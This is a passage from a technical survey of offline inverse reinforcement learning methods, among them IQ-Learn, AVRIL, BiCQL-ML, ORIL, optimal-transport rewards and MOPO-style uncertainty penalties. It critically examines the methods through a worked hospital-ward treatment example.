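Every state in this formula comes from the record. The squared term uses only one next state per entry, so when transitions are random it has the double-sampling bias described in the previous section.

Garg and colleagues tested the offline version on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. They used 1 to 15 expert trajectories, keeping only every fifth or twentieth step. The method did better than behaviour cloning and three other offline methods. With one trajectory, it matched the expert on the two-link arm and came close on the pole. The larger gains they report on Atari games and simulated robots came from a version that could act in the environment.

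### What the penalty decides

Kang notes that $Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)=\log\pi_Q(a|s)$, so the first term of the offline objective is the behaviour cloning loss. Adding any number $c(s)$ to all the Q-values in a state leaves this term unchanged, so only the squared penalty determines which shift is chosen. Kang attributes that choice to the penalty and does not consider it statistical identification of the expert's reward.

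The ward has few enough entries to solve for this preference exactly, using the clinicians' true occupancy measure and the true transition probabilities:

| | Anchored reward | IQ-Learn, very large $\alpha$ | IQ-Learn, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, wait | 0 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Stable, treat | −2.06 | −1.97 | −1.42 |
| Unwell, wait | 0 | −1.07 | −0.72 |
| Unwell, treat | +2.07 | +0.42 | +0.30 |
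| Stable patients treated | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Unwell patients treated | 80% | 80% | 72% |

With a very large $\alpha$, the fit returns the reward with the smallest mean square over the clinicians' entries among all those that reproduce both treatment rates. This reward assigns −1.07 to leaving an unwell patient untreated. A negative value is more plausible than the anchored reward's 0, but nothing in the record supports that particular figure. For the ward with frailer patients, this reward predicts that clinicians would treat 9.5% of stable patients, compared with 6.9% under the anchored reward and 15.4% under the shifted one. Garg and colleagues also offer penalties that bound the reward or force it to vary smoothly, and each would select a different reward from the family.

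With $\alpha=1$, the penalty also pulls the policy away from the clinicians. Garg and colleagues note that the learned policy stays near the expert's but may not equal it. In the ward, the gap is seven or eight percentage points, and more data would not close it. An analyst can detect the gap by comparing the treatment rates from $\pi_Q$ with those from a behavior-cloned policy.

The first term is cloning, so any improvement over a clone has to come from the penalty, the only term that uses next states. An ablation by Garg and colleagues supports this. When they removed the next state by setting the discount to 0 on the pole-balancing task with a single trajectory, training became unstable and the score dropped sharply.

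They also report correlations of 0.67 to 0.99 between learned and true rewards on five simulated tasks. The 0.99, for a one-legged hopping robot, is the correlation between total rewards over whole episodes. Shaping terms largely cancel over an episode, so a learned reward that is badly wrong for individual states could have almost as high a correlation.

IQ-Learn also leaves the reward implicit. The reward it recovers depends on the state, the action and the next state, so scoring a treatment that a patient never received requires a model to predict the patient's next state. Garg and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to the trained $Q$ as future work. They also warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be transferred to an environment with different dynamics.

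### AVRIL and its uncertainty

If many rewards explain the same decisions, an analyst might prefer a distribution over them to a single answer. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts from a prior over rewards and updates it on the expert's choices. Older algorithms draw thousands of candidate rewards and solve a reinforcement learning problem for each one, which is impractical for large problems. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which instead trains two networks once.

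One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, which define a normal distribution $q$. The other outputs values $Q$, whose softmax predicts the expert's actions. Training maximises, summed over entries that also include the next action $a'$,

$$\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(r)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big).$$

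The first term is behavioral cloning again, where $\beta$ represents how consistent the expert is. The second keeps the distribution $q$ close to the prior, under which every reward has mean 0 and variance 1. The third links the networks by penalizing rewards implied by $Q$ that are unlikely under $q$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Chan and van der Schaar prove that when the implied reward equals the mean of $q$, the second term amounts to half the squared reward plus a term that depends on the variance. The squared-reward term is IQ-Learn's penalty with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, except that AVRIL uses the value of the recorded next action instead of the smoothed maximum. The prior therefore selects the mean reward the same way the penalty selects the reward in IQ-Learn. AVRIL has the practical advantage that its reward network can score any state and action without a next state.

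The variance is harder to interpret. On a small gridworld, Chan and van der Schaar found that the standard deviation was high where the expert rarely went, and they read it as a sign of missing demonstrations. That reading is useful, but missing demonstrations account for only part of the uncertainty. Even if the ward's record were unlimited and the analyst knew both treatment rates exactly, the correct posterior under the soft-optimal model and the same prior would still have standard deviations of 0.72 for waiting with a stable patient and 0.67 for treating one. For an unwell patient, they would be 0.58 for waiting and 0.83 for treating. The prior's standard deviation was 1, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour reduces the standard deviation by less than half.

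AVRIL can't represent this remaining uncertainty because it has only one $Q$. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that tying the reward to a single value function makes the posterior much narrower than the true one and gives no uncertainty about the policy. The formula also makes the width of the distribution depend on $\lambda$, which the analyst chooses. For example, if a state-action pair has an implied reward of 0 in every entry and each entry contributes all three terms, the best mean is 0 and the best variance is $1-\lambda$, whether the pair occurs 12 times or 846 times. If the analyst instead evaluates the second term once per pair, the variance falls as the number of entries grows, but $\lambda$ still determines how fast.

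Another problem is that the implied reward changes while the network is still learning to match it. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that ordinary value learning holds the reward fixed, whereas AVRIL trains the reward and the values together. A poor fit can also be mistaken for uncertainty about the reward. If the analyst lets the reward depend only on the state, it cannot explain the choices of the ward's clinicians. The implied rewards for treating and waiting will then differ, and $q$ can only cover both by widening.

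Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on the same three control tasks, also with 1 to 15 trajectories. It reached the demonstrator's performance but sometimes needed more data than methods built only for imitation. A later section covers its use on intensive-care records.

Bajgar and colleagues put the distribution on the values instead, with correlations between them, and use the Bellman equation to derive the distribution of the reward. They recommend training on additional data from outside the expert's trajectories, since uncertainty matters most where the expert did not go. An offline set of non-expert trajectories would be enough.

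### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning was designed for offline reinforcement learning, where the record does contain rewards. An ordinary learned $Q$ can be far too high for actions that the record lacks, and a policy that maximises $Q$ will choose exactly those actions. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the Bellman error:

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}\big[(Q-\mathcal BQ)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{record},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

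Here $\mathcal BQ$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and $\mu$ is a broad distribution over actions, such as the current policy. The penalty lowers the values of actions from $\mu$ and raises those of recorded actions. The common soft version replaces the average over $\mu$ with the smoothed maximum $V_Q(s)$. The penalty then becomes $\alpha$ times the cloning loss, so, as Garg and colleagues observe, offline IQ-Learn has the same objective as conservative Q-learning with every reward set to 0.

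With one number per state-action pair, fixed targets $y$ and half the squared error, setting the derivative to zero shows what the penalty does:

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi_Q(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{record}}(a|s)}-1\Big).$$

Each correction lowers an action's value if the learned policy takes it more often than the clinicians did in the data, and raises it if the policy takes it less often. The reward guessed in the first section, which valued only stability, produced a policy that treated 52% of stable patients, while the clinicians treated 10%. One correction with $\alpha=0.1$ lowers the policy's rate to 43%.

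*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, if the policy changes slowly, conservative Q-learning's estimate of a policy's value is a lower bound on the true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates the size of the underestimate in each state to the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the policy and the record, $\sum_a(\pi-\pi_{\text{record}})^2/\pi_{\text{record}}$. For the ward's unwell patients, the divergence is 0.25 for a policy that always treats and 4 for one that never does. The same paper found that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated locomotion tasks as the share of random data in the record rose. This result matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which often relies on diverse data.

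### BiCQL-ML

*BiCQL-ML* applies conservative Q-learning to a dataset without rewards by alternating between two levels, neither of which trains a policy. The lower level runs the soft version of conservative Q-learning on the whole dataset under the current reward. The upper level is meant to change the reward so that the expert's actions become more likely under the softmax of $Q$.

As the paper acknowledges, the likelihood in the upper level doesn't depend on the reward while $Q$ is fixed, so its gradient with respect to the reward is zero. The method instead uses a regression that fits the reward to the inverse soft Bellman value, $Q(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s')$, at the expert's entries. This regression only finds the reward that the current $Q$ already implies, without making any expert action more likely. The push to imitate the expert comes from the conservative penalty in the lower level,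 and the regression then carries its effect on $Q$ over to the reward.

In the ward example, suppose the lower level makes one correction with $\alpha=0.1$ between refits of the reward. If we start from the guessed reward, the treatment rate for stable patients falls from 52% to 43%, then to 36%, and eventually to 10%. At 10%, the ratio in the formula is 1, so the penalty has no further effect.

The method stops changing a reward as soon as its softmax policy matches the record, and every shaped version of that reward matches the record too. If the method started from either the anchored or the shifted reward in the section on what the record can tell, it would therefore return that reward unchanged. *BiCQL-ML* proves convergence to a unique solution, but only by assuming that each round of updates brings any two rewards closer together. That assumption is false for a reward table with a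 free entry for each state and action, because the updates leave both of these rewards where they are. A restricted reward model could satisfy it, though the paper doesn't show that its neural network does.

The other problem is that the penalty favors the average behavior of everyone in the record, not just the expert's. Suppose half the entries with unwell patients come from the clinicians, who treat 80% of them, and half from a ward that treats only 20%. The penalty then vanishes at a treatment rate of 50%. The regression step uses only the expert's entries, but it cannot correct this because it only reproduces $Q$. The method needs either a record that comes almost entirely from the expert or a penalty computed on the expert data alone.

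The paper's other guarantee is that the expert is optimal under the learned reward. The proof requires the learned policy to take the expert's action with probability 1, but the paper assumes that the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. If treating and waiting were both optimal for the ward's unwell patients, the two actions would have equal values, and a softmax policy would treat 50% of those patients rather than 80%.

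The experiments used four simulated robots (a half-cheetah, a hopper, a walker and an ant) with demonstrations from Ho and Ermon's work. The baselines were behaviour cloning, ValueDICE and Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an adversarial method that normally learns by acting in the environment. With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML beat all three on every robot except the half-cheetah, where ValueDICE was slightly ahead. With ten trajectories, it matched or beat the baselines on all four robots. The paper presents its results as learning curves, without a table of scores, and does not compare the method with IQ-Learn, CLARE or other methods that infer a reward offline.

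The curves do not measure offline performance either. To test a learned reward, the paper trains a policy on it with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns by acting in the simulator, and counts the environment steps needed. This shows that the reward can guide an agent that is free to experiment, but a hospital would have to optimise the reward on the same fixed record, which the paper doesn't test. The paper also doesn't compare the learned reward with the simulator's true reward, or vary $\alpha$.

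### Data, tuning and warning signs

| | IQ-Learn | AVRIL | BiCQL-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fixes the level of the values | Penalty on large rewards | Prior and $\lambda$ | Starting reward and model |
| Data | Expert entries with next states | Expert entries with next states and next actions | Record close to the expert's behaviour |
| Main settings | $\alpha$, penalty type, entropy weight | $\lambda$, $\beta$, prior | $\alpha$, steps per level |
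| Warning sign | Treatment rates drift from the record | Variance follows $\lambda$ | Reward changes with the random start |

Tuning is harder than the published results suggest. Garg and colleagues found that the best entropy weight lay between 0.001 and 0.01 depending on the task, and they could judge each setting by running the policy in the simulator. An analyst who has only recorded demonstrations can check the likelihood of held-out decisions, which can show that a penalty is too strong but not that the values are at the wrong level.

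Refitting with different settings and random starts gives a more informative check. Differences in $Q$ between two actions in the same state should barely change, because the expert's choices determine them. If they change by more than that, the fit is unstable or the dataset has too few examples of one of the actions. The rewards may change a great deal even when training has gone well, and any finding that changes with them comes from the settings.

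GenPQR remains the better way to obtain a reward if the analyst can defend a normalisation. Among IQ-Learn, AVRIL and BiCQL-ML, IQ-Learn is the strongest when the main aim is to learn a policy from a few expert trajectories. AVRIL is worth trying when the analyst needs a reward that can score any state and action, but its standard deviations don't capture the full uncertainty. BiCQL-ML needs to be tested against behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn on a fixed dataset before anyone relies on it.

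## Scoring a large unlabelled record with a few expert trajectories

A hospital may have a few dozen stays that a panel of senior clinicians has judged exemplary, and thousands more that nobody has assessed. The exemplary stays are expert data. The rest, called the log here, contains good and bad decisions in unknown proportions. BiCQL-ML, from the previous section, goes wrong on such a mixture because its penalty favours the average decision-maker. A simpler recipe uses the log differently:

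1. Learn a score that separates the expert's behaviour from the rest.
2. Write the score into every entry of the record as its reward.
3. Run offline reinforcement learning on the result, as if the hospital had recorded those rewards.

### A classifier trained against the log

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, introduced a version called ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning). It trains a classifier $R(s)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, by minimising

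$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log R(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[-\log(1-R(s))].$$

This classifier is much the same as Ho and Ermon's, but it uses the fixed log instead of fresh samples from the current policy. With unlimited data, the best score for a state is $d_E/(d_E+d_U)$, where $d_E$ is the state's share of the expert data and $d_U$ is its share of the log.

The loss treats the whole log as failure, although some of it is good. Suppose that half the log in the ward example comes from the expert clinicians and half from a ward that never treats anyone, and that the classifier sees actions as well as states. Treating an unwell patient accounts for 4.8% of the expert data and 2.4% of the log, so the classifier scores it 0.67, even though only the experts do it. With a small sample, a flexible network can do worse by memorising the expert's entries, scoring them 1 and everything else 0.

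Positive-unlabelled learning corrects the loss. Let $\eta$ be the share of the log that is as good as the expert data. The average loss on the log is then a mixture of the loss on good entries and the loss on failures. The expert data supply an estimate of the former, so subtraction gives the latter without a single labelled failure:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[-\log(1-R)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[-\log(1-R)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-R)].$$

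Adding $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log R]$ gives ORIL's full loss, which is minimised by the score $\eta\,d_E/d_U$. With $\eta=0.5$, treating an unwell patient scores 1 instead of 0.67, and leaving one untreated scores 0.12 instead of 0.19. The old and new scores both increase with $d_E/d_U$, so with unlimited data the correction keeps the ranking of entries and changes only the gaps between their scores. Those gaps matter because reinforcement learning adds scores up over time.

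The analyst has to choose $\eta$, and setting it too high breaks the loss. If only a quarter of the log came from the experts, treating an unwell patient would account for 1.2% of it. With $\eta$ still at 0.5, the method would subtract 2.4%, and training could lower the loss without limit by pushing the score for treating an unwell patient towards 1. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, which stops the estimated loss on failures from falling below zero. Żołna and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5 on every task, and the method still worked although only about a quarter of their robot episodes were successful. In a hospital, $\eta$ is a judgement about how much ordinary care matches the panel's standard, so refitting the model with several values is worthwhile.

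They tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, working from camera images. Each task had 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 successful ones served as demonstrations. The classifier trained on only half of the log, which limits memorisation, and then scored all of it. Two of the tasks show the range of results:

| Average return | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
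| Cloning everything | 103 | 210 |
| Score of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the log | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier without the positive-unlabelled correction | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The correction helped on both tasks. Żołna and colleagues say ORIL closely approaches the result with the true reward, which is fair for stacking but overstated for sliding, where it reached about two thirds of that result. When they doubled a simulated walker's data by adding poor episodes, ORIL's return went from 829 to 836, while the return from cloning all the data fell from 396 to 248. On a humanoid, however, ORIL's return fell by 27%.

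### Adding a few human labels

A successful episode usually contains many steps at which the task is not yet solved. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, studied two ways to handle this on similar robot tasks. The first, the time-guided reward, labels each demonstration 0 up to a fixed step and 1 afterwards, and labels every step of the log 0. To refine these rough labels, they split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier's predictions as new labels for the other half. In the second, annotators mark every step of a few demonstrations as solved or unsolved, and every step of the log is again labelled 0.

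With 181 to 371 demonstrations per task, the refined time-guided reward was among the best methods on all four tasks. Step-by-step labels on only 16 to 47 demonstrations gave similar results, close to those with the true reward. Training on the labelled steps alone did much worse on most tasks, and eight times as many labels seldom made up the difference, so the unlabelled log contributed much of the performance. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but help with 20 to 50.

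The experiments used a further 59 to 101 labelled episodes per task to choose between reward models, always more than the step-labelled method used for training. A hospital would have to pay clinicians for those labels too, so a fair budget has to include them.

The choice of offline learning algorithm mattered as much as the labels. Both papers relied on critic-regularised regression, which copies a logged action only when a learned critic rates it above the policy's own choice. D4PG, which does not stay close to the logged actions, failed completely when Konyushkova and colleagues trained it with the same learned reward. Offline learning can sometimes succeed with wrong rewards, so a good policy is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

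### Distance from an expert trajectory

When the expert data and the log barely overlap, a classifier scores nearly every log entry close to 0, so the scores no longer distinguish entries that are closer to the expert from those that are further away. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, cite this weakness as a main reason to use optimal transport, which measures how far apart two sets of points are even when they share none.

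Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, apply it one trajectory at a time. Give each of the $T$ states in a logged trajectory a weight of $1/T$, and each of the $T'$ states in an expert trajectory a weight of $1/T'$. The method finds the cheapest plan $\mu^*$ for moving the first set of weights onto the second, where $c$ is the distance between two states. Each logged state then gets its own transport bill as a negative reward:

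$$r(s_t)=-\sum_{t'=1}^{T'}c(s_t,s^E_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

No network needs training for this step. Labelling a million entries took about a minute.

Suppose a patient's state is a single severity number, and the expert's patient went from 6 to 4 to 2 over three days. The table gives the total reward for four logged patients, with the transport totals multiplied by three to match the scale of the others. The last two columns show simpler rules that *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compares with optimal transport. One penalizes each logged state by its distance to the nearest expert state, and the other, segment matching, by its distance to the expert's state at the same stage.

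| Logged patient | Optimal transport | Nearest expert state | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 2 (recovers) | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2, 5, 8 (deteriorates) | −3 | −3 | −11 |
| 4, 4, 4 (no change) | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 6, 2, 1 (recovers faster) | −3 | −1 | −3 |

Optimal transport ignores the order of states, so the recovering and deteriorating patients get the same total. The nearest-state rule gives its best total to the patient who never improves. Segment matching separates recovery from deterioration, but it assumes every patient should progress at the expert's pace, so it penalizes the fastest recovery as much as a slower one from a worse start.

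Luo and colleagues tested their method with a single demonstration on nine standard datasets of simulated walking and running robots, where 100 on each dataset means expert performance. Its total across the nine was 685.5, against 692.4 with the true reward, 588.5 for ORIL and 466.7 for cloning the whole log. With ten demonstrations, its total was 694.3. The comparison with ORIL is informative because both methods passed their scores to the same offline learner, implicit Q-learning.

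### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise with several rules, two distances and a stronger offline learner, ReBRAC. Their totals on the same nine datasets were:

| Reward | Implicit Q-learning, cosine distance | Implicit Q-learning, Euclidean distance | Tuned ReBRAC, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 662 | 698 | 752 |
| Optimal transport restricted to nearby time steps | 695 | 660 | 759 |
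| Segment matching | 709 | 691 | 759 |
| Nearest expert state | 679 | 692 | 758 |
| True reward | 709 | 709 | 796 |

Changing the distance reverses the order of the two transport methods, so the results don't show that either is better in general. With ReBRAC, all four rules score about the same, about 40 points below the true reward. The near-parity that Luo and colleagues reported therefore seems partly due to a learner that could not make full use of the true reward. Dong and colleagues also picked the best ReBRAC settings for each reward by running the policies in the simulator, which is a problem for offline use. With default settings, segment matching scored 2 instead of 44 on one dataset.

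As the number of expert demonstrations rose from 1 to 20, the two rules that ignore time got worse, while the two that account for time did not. Without timing, a logged state could match different stages in different demonstrations. Hospital patients enter at different stages of illness, which is a reason to align their stays on a clinical event before measuring any distance. Choosing the distance also takes medical judgement, because treating a difference of ten heartbeats per minute as equal to ten units of blood pressure makes that choice part of the reward.

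Other recent methods change where the score comes from. *TROFI* (2025) learns it from ranked trajectories, which suits a panel that finds it easier to compare two stays than to pick perfect ones. In *PROF* (2025), a language model writes the reward as code. The paper reports results equal to or better than four imitation methods, but it copied the figures for those methods from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) replaces the single number with labels in words. *DexDICE* (2026) still uses the ratio of expert data to log. It computes one ratio for a safe expert and another for a high-performing one, and assumes that the log covers the behaviour of both.

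### Resemblance to the expert is not the expert's reward

All these scores (apart from those based on rankings or written code) measure how much an entry looks like the expert's. The expert's reward is meant to explain why the expert acted that way, and the two come apart when a good decision is unusual. Suppose the log comes from another ward, run like the first except that unwell patients get the more effective new drug from the first section in place of the clinicians' standard one. With unlimited data, the classifier gives these scores:

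| State and action | Share of expert data | Share of log | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, wait | 84.6% | 85.5% | 0.50 |
| Stable, standard drug | 9.4% | 9.5% | 0.50 |
| Unwell, wait | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.55 |
| Unwell, standard drug | 4.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Unwell, new drug | 0% | 4.0% | 0.00 |

The new drug is the better one, but it scores 0, while doing nothing scores 0.55. The new drug still ranks last when the scores are used to plan ahead. With the ward's discount of 0.5 and the best decisions afterwards, the standard drug has a long-run value of 1.69, waiting 1.39 and the new drug 0.56. If the reward is instead 1 for each step spent stable, the values in the same order are 0.74, 0.47 and 0.95, which makes the new drug the best action. The positive-unlabelled correction cannot help, because it looks for log entries that resemble the expert data, and the new drug never appears in the expert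 data.

ORIL's own version, which scores states without actions, does worse here. The clinicians' patients are unwell 6.0% of the time and the other ward's only 5.0%, because the new drug works better. Being unwell therefore scores 0.55 and being stable 0.50, and a policy optimised on that score never treats anyone. The robot tasks avoided this problem because their logs contained mostly failures, so looking like the expert was nearly the same as succeeding. The problem can arise when the log records competent care by other doctors. Before using a score, an analyst should list the actions with the lowest scores and ask a clinician whether any of them are good.

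### Updating the score as the policy changes

*Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly objects that ORIL and the time-guided reward fix the score before the policy exists, so the score compares the expert with whoever produced the log rather than with the policy being trained. In the example above, comparing the expert with the policy corrects the worst error. A policy that never treats leaves patients unwell 9.1% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the clinicians. A classifier trained against that policy would score being unwell at 0.40 and being stable at 0.51, so the next policy would start treating.

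To estimate where the new policy would go, the paper's algorithm, CAMERON, combines three sources:

1. It draws entries from the log itself.
2. It simulates short courses of decisions in a learned dynamics model, at most ten steps long because the model's errors accumulate.
3. It trains a classifier and a generator together to produce states and actions that the policy would reach later on.

A new round of classification against the expert data then updates the score, the conservative offline method COMBO updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

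On three simulated robots, with a log that mixed random and mediocre behaviour, CAMERON beat ORIL and the time-guided reward and came close to COMBO trained with the true costs. Leaving out any one of the three sources made CAMERON worse on the half-cheetah, the only robot on which the paper tested this, and leaving out the log hurt least. This evidence is limited because the paper reports normalised results as box plots and kept the best policy from each of five runs. A hospital could not identify those policies without trying them on patients.

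Updating the score does not help the new drug either. When training succeeds, the policy matches the clinicians, who never prescribed the drug. CAMERON therefore uses the log to imitate the expert more faithfully. An analyst who hopes the log contains something better than the expert's practice needs a reward tied to outcomes, such as one normalised with outcome data, which GenPQR allows.

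## Learning the dynamics and penalising uncertain predictions

CAMERON simulates part of its training data in a learned dynamics model. The methods in this section rely on such a model throughout, and its errors distort the inferred reward as well as the policy. People choose actions for the consequences they expect, so we can infer how much they value those consequences only if we know what they expected.

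The ward can show how much this matters. Take the reward with two penalties from the section on feature expectations, one for each unwell step and one for each treatment. The penalties that reproduce the clinicians' treatment rates of 10% and 80% depend on how often the analyst assumes treatment works:

| Assumed success rate of treating an unwell patient | Penalty per unwell step | Penalty per treatment |
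|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| 50% (true rate) | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 2.6 |

If treatment rarely works, only a strong dislike of illness can explain why clinicians choose it. All three rows fit the recorded choices perfectly.

With a small record, the analyst can misestimate how often treatment works and so infer the wrong illness penalty. Among 1,000 entries, about 48 show a treated unwell patient, so the observed success rate could plausibly be as low as 36%, which gives a penalty of 16.7, or as high as 64%, which gives 8.8. The clinicians may also be wrong about the success rate. If they believe that treatment works 90% of the time, their real illness penalty is 6.4, but an analyst with a perfect model of the ward would infer 11.4.

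These errors carry over to later uses of the reward. Suppose the analyst assumes a 90% success rate, infers penalties of 6.4 and 2.6, and then corrects the success rate to 50% without refitting the reward. The soft-optimal policy for that reward under the corrected rate treats only half of the unwell patients.

### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to estimate three things from the demonstrations: the reward, the real dynamics, and the agent's belief about the dynamics. Their method maximises the likelihood of everything in the record:

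$$\sum_{(s,a,s')}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)+\log P_\theta(s'|s,a)\big].$$

The first term fits the soft-optimal policy to the recorded choices, and that policy depends on both the reward and the dynamics the expert believes in. The second term fits the real dynamics to the recorded next states. If the expert knows the real dynamics, the choices are also evidence about what actions do, including actions whose results were not recorded.

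For example, suppose the analyst knows what happens to stable patients and that the treatment penalty is 3.1. The two treatment rates then imply that treatment works on half of unwell patients, even if nobody recorded any outcomes. If the penalty is unknown, the ward's choices don't help estimate the success rate, because every row of the table fits them equally well. The best estimate is then the recorded share of successes. Joint estimation helps when a few reward parameters have to explain choices in many states.

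Herman and colleagues ran a test of this kind. An agent crossed a grid laid over a satellite image, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. The reward had two weights, one for the brightness of the image and one for the goal, while the dynamics had 45 parameters. Estimating the reward and dynamics jointly predicted the agent's choices better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with dynamics estimated beforehand. It also needed far fewer demonstrations and produced more accurate dynamics. The advantage held when they applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image.

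In these tests, Herman and colleagues set the agent's belief equal to the real dynamics, so the results don't show how well the method handles experts who are mistaken about the dynamics. The method also has to solve the soft Bellman equation again at every step and compute how the solution changes with each parameter. That is feasible for a grid but not for patients described by dozens of continuous measurements.

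### Ensembles and the uncertainty penalty

For larger problems, the usual approach is to first fit a neural network that predicts the mean and variance of the next state from the current state and action. A policy optimised in this model tends to exploit the model's errors, because optimisation favours actions that lead to high reward in the model, even where its predictions are wrong.

An ensemble helps to locate regions where the dataset has few entries. The analyst trains several dynamics networks separately on the same dataset, usually with different random initialisations or resampled data. The networks make similar predictions where data is plentiful but may disagree where it is sparse, so the spread of their predictions indicates how sparse the data is.

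*MOPO* (2020), a method for offline reinforcement learning with known rewards, turns uncertainty into an uncertainty penalty:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that error is penalised. The algorithm simulates decisions in the learned model, subtracts the penalty from each simulated reward and trains a policy on the results.

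There are several ways to measure $u$. *MOBODY* (2025) trains seven networks, computes the standard deviation of their predictions for each state variable, and sets $u$ to the largest. The example below applies this rule to three networks that predict a patient's severity score for the next day. The reward is minus the predicted severity.

| | Common drug | Rarely used drug |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted severity | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 1, 3, 5 |
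| Average reward | −5.00 | −3.00 |
| Disagreement $u$ | 0.08 | 1.63 |
| Penalised reward, $\lambda=1$ | −5.08 | −4.63 |
| Penalised reward, $\lambda=2$ | −5.16 | −6.27 |

Without a penalty, the policy selects the rarely used drug. It switches to the common one when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.3. The record contains no evidence about which side of 1.3 is right, so choosing $\lambda$ means judging how much risk to accept.

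Descriptions of MOPO differ on what its penalty measures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as disagreement between networks, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the original work tried only the largest variance that any network predicts, which is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the outcome itself. Later work tried alternatives within the same algorithm.

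The difference matters in a hospital. Suppose patients respond very differently to the common drug, and the networks have learned this from thousands of entries and predict a variance of 2. For the rare drug, the data include only a handful of similar patients, and the networks predict a variance of 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, a penalty based on predicted variance gives −7.0 for the common drug and −3.5 for the rare one, which favours the rare drug despite the lack of data. Simulated robots move deterministically, so a large predicted variance there mostly reflects what the network failed to learn. Patients' responses are random, so disagreement between networks is the safer measure for them. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) also uses epistemic uncertainty in a MOPO-style method for real robots.

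MOPO guarantees that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small, provided $u$ is a valid bound on the model's error. In practice, people compute $u$ with ensemble heuristics, which may not give a valid bound. If the best treatment rarely appears in the record, the guarantee does not ensure that MOPO will find it.

### Offline ML-IRL: a likelihood with a model inside

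Offline ML-IRL, the method of *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, puts this penalty into a search for the reward. It needs diverse data to fit a dynamics model $\hat P$ and expert data to fit the reward parameters $\theta$. The problem has two levels:

$$\max_\theta\;L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

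The upper level finds the reward that makes the expert's decisions most likely. The lower level finds the soft-optimal policy for a given reward in the learned model, with an uncertainty penalty $U$ that is a negative number. The upper level alone would be behaviour cloning, but the lower level restricts the search to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward, given the learned dynamics and the penalty.

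$L(\theta)$ is hard to optimise directly, because the expert acted in the real world while the policy acts in the model. The paper separates the two. It writes $\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ as $Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)$, with $U$ now part of the reward. If the model were exact, the values along a trajectory would telescope, as in IQ-Learn, and leave only the value of the starting state. This gives the surrogate likelihood:

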